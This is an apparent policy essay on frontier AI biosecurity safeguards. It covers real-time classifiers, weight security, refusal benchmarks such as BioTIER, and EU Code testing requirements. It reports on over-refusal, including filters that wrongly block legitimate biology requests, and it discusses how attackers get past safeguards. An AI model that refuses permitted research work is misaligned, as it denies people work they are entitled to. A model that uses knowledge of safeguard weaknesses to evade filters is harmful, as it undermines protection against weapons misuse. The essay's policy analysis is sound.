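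In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of content about weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that stealing a file as large as the weights would take longer and be easier to notice.

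The evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff judged that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but every participant in the planning trial still made critical mistakes. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also reports that a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 found no uplift. Even the group without AI did well, so the pilot showed little about whether AI helps.

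OpenAI took a similar step two months later, when it placed ChatGPT agent in the "High" category for biological and chemical capability without "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, praised the ChatGPT agent decision but asked how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop a malicious user.

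Google DeepMind and xAI also came to rely on safeguards for their most powerful models, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. It reports that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, while Google DeepMind and xAI had published almost none. This evidence matters because once a company can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability, its safety case depends entirely on its safeguards.

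Later evidence has not established whether Opus 4 needed the extra protection. The eight-week laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant uplift but could not rule out a doubling. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had expected thresholds to produce clearer answers and had hoped to use them to persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty made that case weak.

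The decision still looks reasonable, because Anthropic said the safeguards had proved feasible with an acceptable burden on its operations. They also gave the company practice before the need for them became clearer, a benefit that the simple calculation leaves out. By August 2026, its assessments indicated that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

Some evidence also comes from real use. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that over the previous eight months it had disrupted operations that included attempts at biological misuse. According to the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company was uncertain what the scientists involved were trying to do. These cases suggest that people with expertise seek help from models, but they do not show how much Opus 4 would have helped a novice, which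 was the question in 2025. Most of this later evidence also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its precautions as wise.

### How to measure a safeguard

A safeguard's value depends on how much harm it prevents. If the safeguard in the calculation prevented a tenth of the loss instead of half, the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 5%, the top of the range.

Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires more thorough testing of a safeguard the more a provider's decision depends on it. The provider must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has defeated it or switched it off, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. The tests must include skilled people trying to get past it. The Model Report must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model to the risk when safeguards are in place, so the AI Office can see how much depends on the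 safeguards.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of whether models answer dangerous questions or refuse harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone, answer another 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, for everyone. Across 52 models, refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the lowest score was 75%. The cautious models' mistakes were mostly on questions close to the boundary, so a provider can probably make a model much safer without blocking ordinary biology.

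A small error rate can affect many people. If ten million biology requests include 100 dangerous ones, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. BioTIER could not reliably detect a 1% error rate, because by the rule for clean trials, a model that answers all 144 harmless questions could still be refusing up to about 2% of similar ones. BioTIER also does not yet test how well safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them, so a high score is evidence only that they work against people who ask directly.

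The industry does not yet know which combination of safeguards works best. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, makes no claim about an ideal mix because researchers are still working out how to measure resilience to attackers.

In June 2026, Sudarshan and Righetti (2026), in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, proposed a way to make such measurements comparable. It would add several things to the Code:

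- Providers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with how often they block harmless requests. Appendix 3.3 does not ask for this second figure.
- They would report in a standard form how easily testers got past the safeguards and how capable the model remained when they did.
- They would assess each major version of the service separately.
- The required safeguards would become stronger as uplift increased within a tier, and providers would explain how they reassess them after new findings.
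- Vetted researchers would get wider access, with extra oversight to compensate for looser restrictions.

Separate assessments matter because a single safeguard score for the model would not describe the protection in either of two cases in Anthropic's risk report. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the real-time classifiers, and people with US security clearances can use a version of the model without those classifiers on isolated government networks.

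Sudarshan and Righetti also sketch composite "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a service is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. A composite could mislead if it averaged the protections, because even an excellent filter on a public service does nothing against someone who steals the weights. When protections cover different routes of attack, the level should match the weakest protection.

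GovAI's October report recommends linking each capability threshold to a named response. Under the Code, providers need to give only a high-level description of the safeguards at each tier, so it is hard to check afterwards whether a provider did what it planned.

### How weak evidence misdirects safeguards

A mitigation can raise a provider's test score while barely reducing the hazard. For example, a provider might train a filter until the model refuses 99% of a list of dangerous questions. But Anthropic expects that a non-expert making a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Many of those questions would concern ordinary laboratory problems that appear on no list, so the filter would greatly improve the refusal score but hardly change how much help a patient attacker could get.

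Overly broad safeguards burden legitimate research. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology requests to a less capable model, knowing that this would frustrate biologists. The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it would otherwise have had to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. It rewrote the filter's rules with experts' help, and in August 2026 reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. Even then, Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Separating harmful requests from legitimate ones is partly an inherent difficulty, since scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic checked that the new filter still "generally" caught harmful requests but published no rate in the announcement, so outsiders can judge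 the benefit to users better than any loss of safety.

A good test result can also become outdated. During the three months SecureBio spent finishing BioTIER, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began to refuse fewer. An earlier score for GPT-5.5 Pro or Grok 4.20 would have falsely reassured a regulator who relied on it. The Code requires a new Model Report if something materially undermines the case for release, but a provider that tests its safeguards only at release may not notice such a change.

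Risks that are hard to measure may get no safeguards. Suppose a provider faces two risks, each with a loss of 200 units. Its tests indicate a 1% annual probability for the first, but the second could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The expected annual loss from the first is 2 units. For the second it is about 4.3, if every value in the range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. A provider that acts only on firm measurements will spend its whole budget on the first. The Code may encourage this, because it requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. For harmful manipulation, a provider could define its tier by whatever an existing test measures, find that the model is below it, and do nothing more.

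Thresholds can stay in place after the conditions that justified them have changed, as the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations shows. The problem would be less obvious with a ratio such as Anthropic's 2.8. If search engines with built-in AI raised the control group's score from 25% to 40%, even a perfect score would be only 2.5 times as high, so no model could reach the threshold, however dangerous it was.

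### Acting before the risk is well measured

One reply is that providers don't need a good measurement before adopting safeguards that they can combine, withdraw and review. Mistakes are then fairly easy to correct, and running the safeguard produces evidence about it. For example, a crude filter let most people use Fable 5 while Anthropic built a better one. Providers can also tighten or end a measure after reviewing it. In November 2025, Anthropic began exempting individuals at large organisations instead of whole organisations. It has also cut back its analysis of past conversations, which it had not found useful enough.

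Combining safeguards also helps. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if they failed independently. But filters trained on similar examples may miss the same attacks, so a provider needs to test the layers together before claiming that figure.

The argument fails when a provider can't reverse its decision, as when it publishes a model's weights. It also fails if review never produces an answer, for instance because newer models appear before a long study ends. A temporary measure may then stay in place because nobody has the evidence to remove it. A provider can reduce this risk by setting a review date and stating which findings would make it relax or tighten the safeguard.

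Other companies' choices limit what one provider's safeguards can achieve. SecureBio estimates that models with downloadable weights are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and the most cautious downloadable model refused less than half of the dangerous questions. Strong safeguards on a closed model might therefore delay an attacker by only a few months, though that delay can be valuable if defenders use it. In cybersecurity, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a powerful model so they could strengthen their systems before its wider release. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

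The reply is weakest for the most capable models, because the safeguards may no longer be cheap. Anthropic's February 2026 review cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic responded by separating the safeguards it would adopt regardless of its competitors from those it recommended for the whole industry. A signatory to the Code cannot make the same distinction, because Measure 4.2 forbids it to proceed if it judges a risk unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. The signatory could still redefine its tiers so that the risk became acceptable, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether the reasons in the changelog were good enough.
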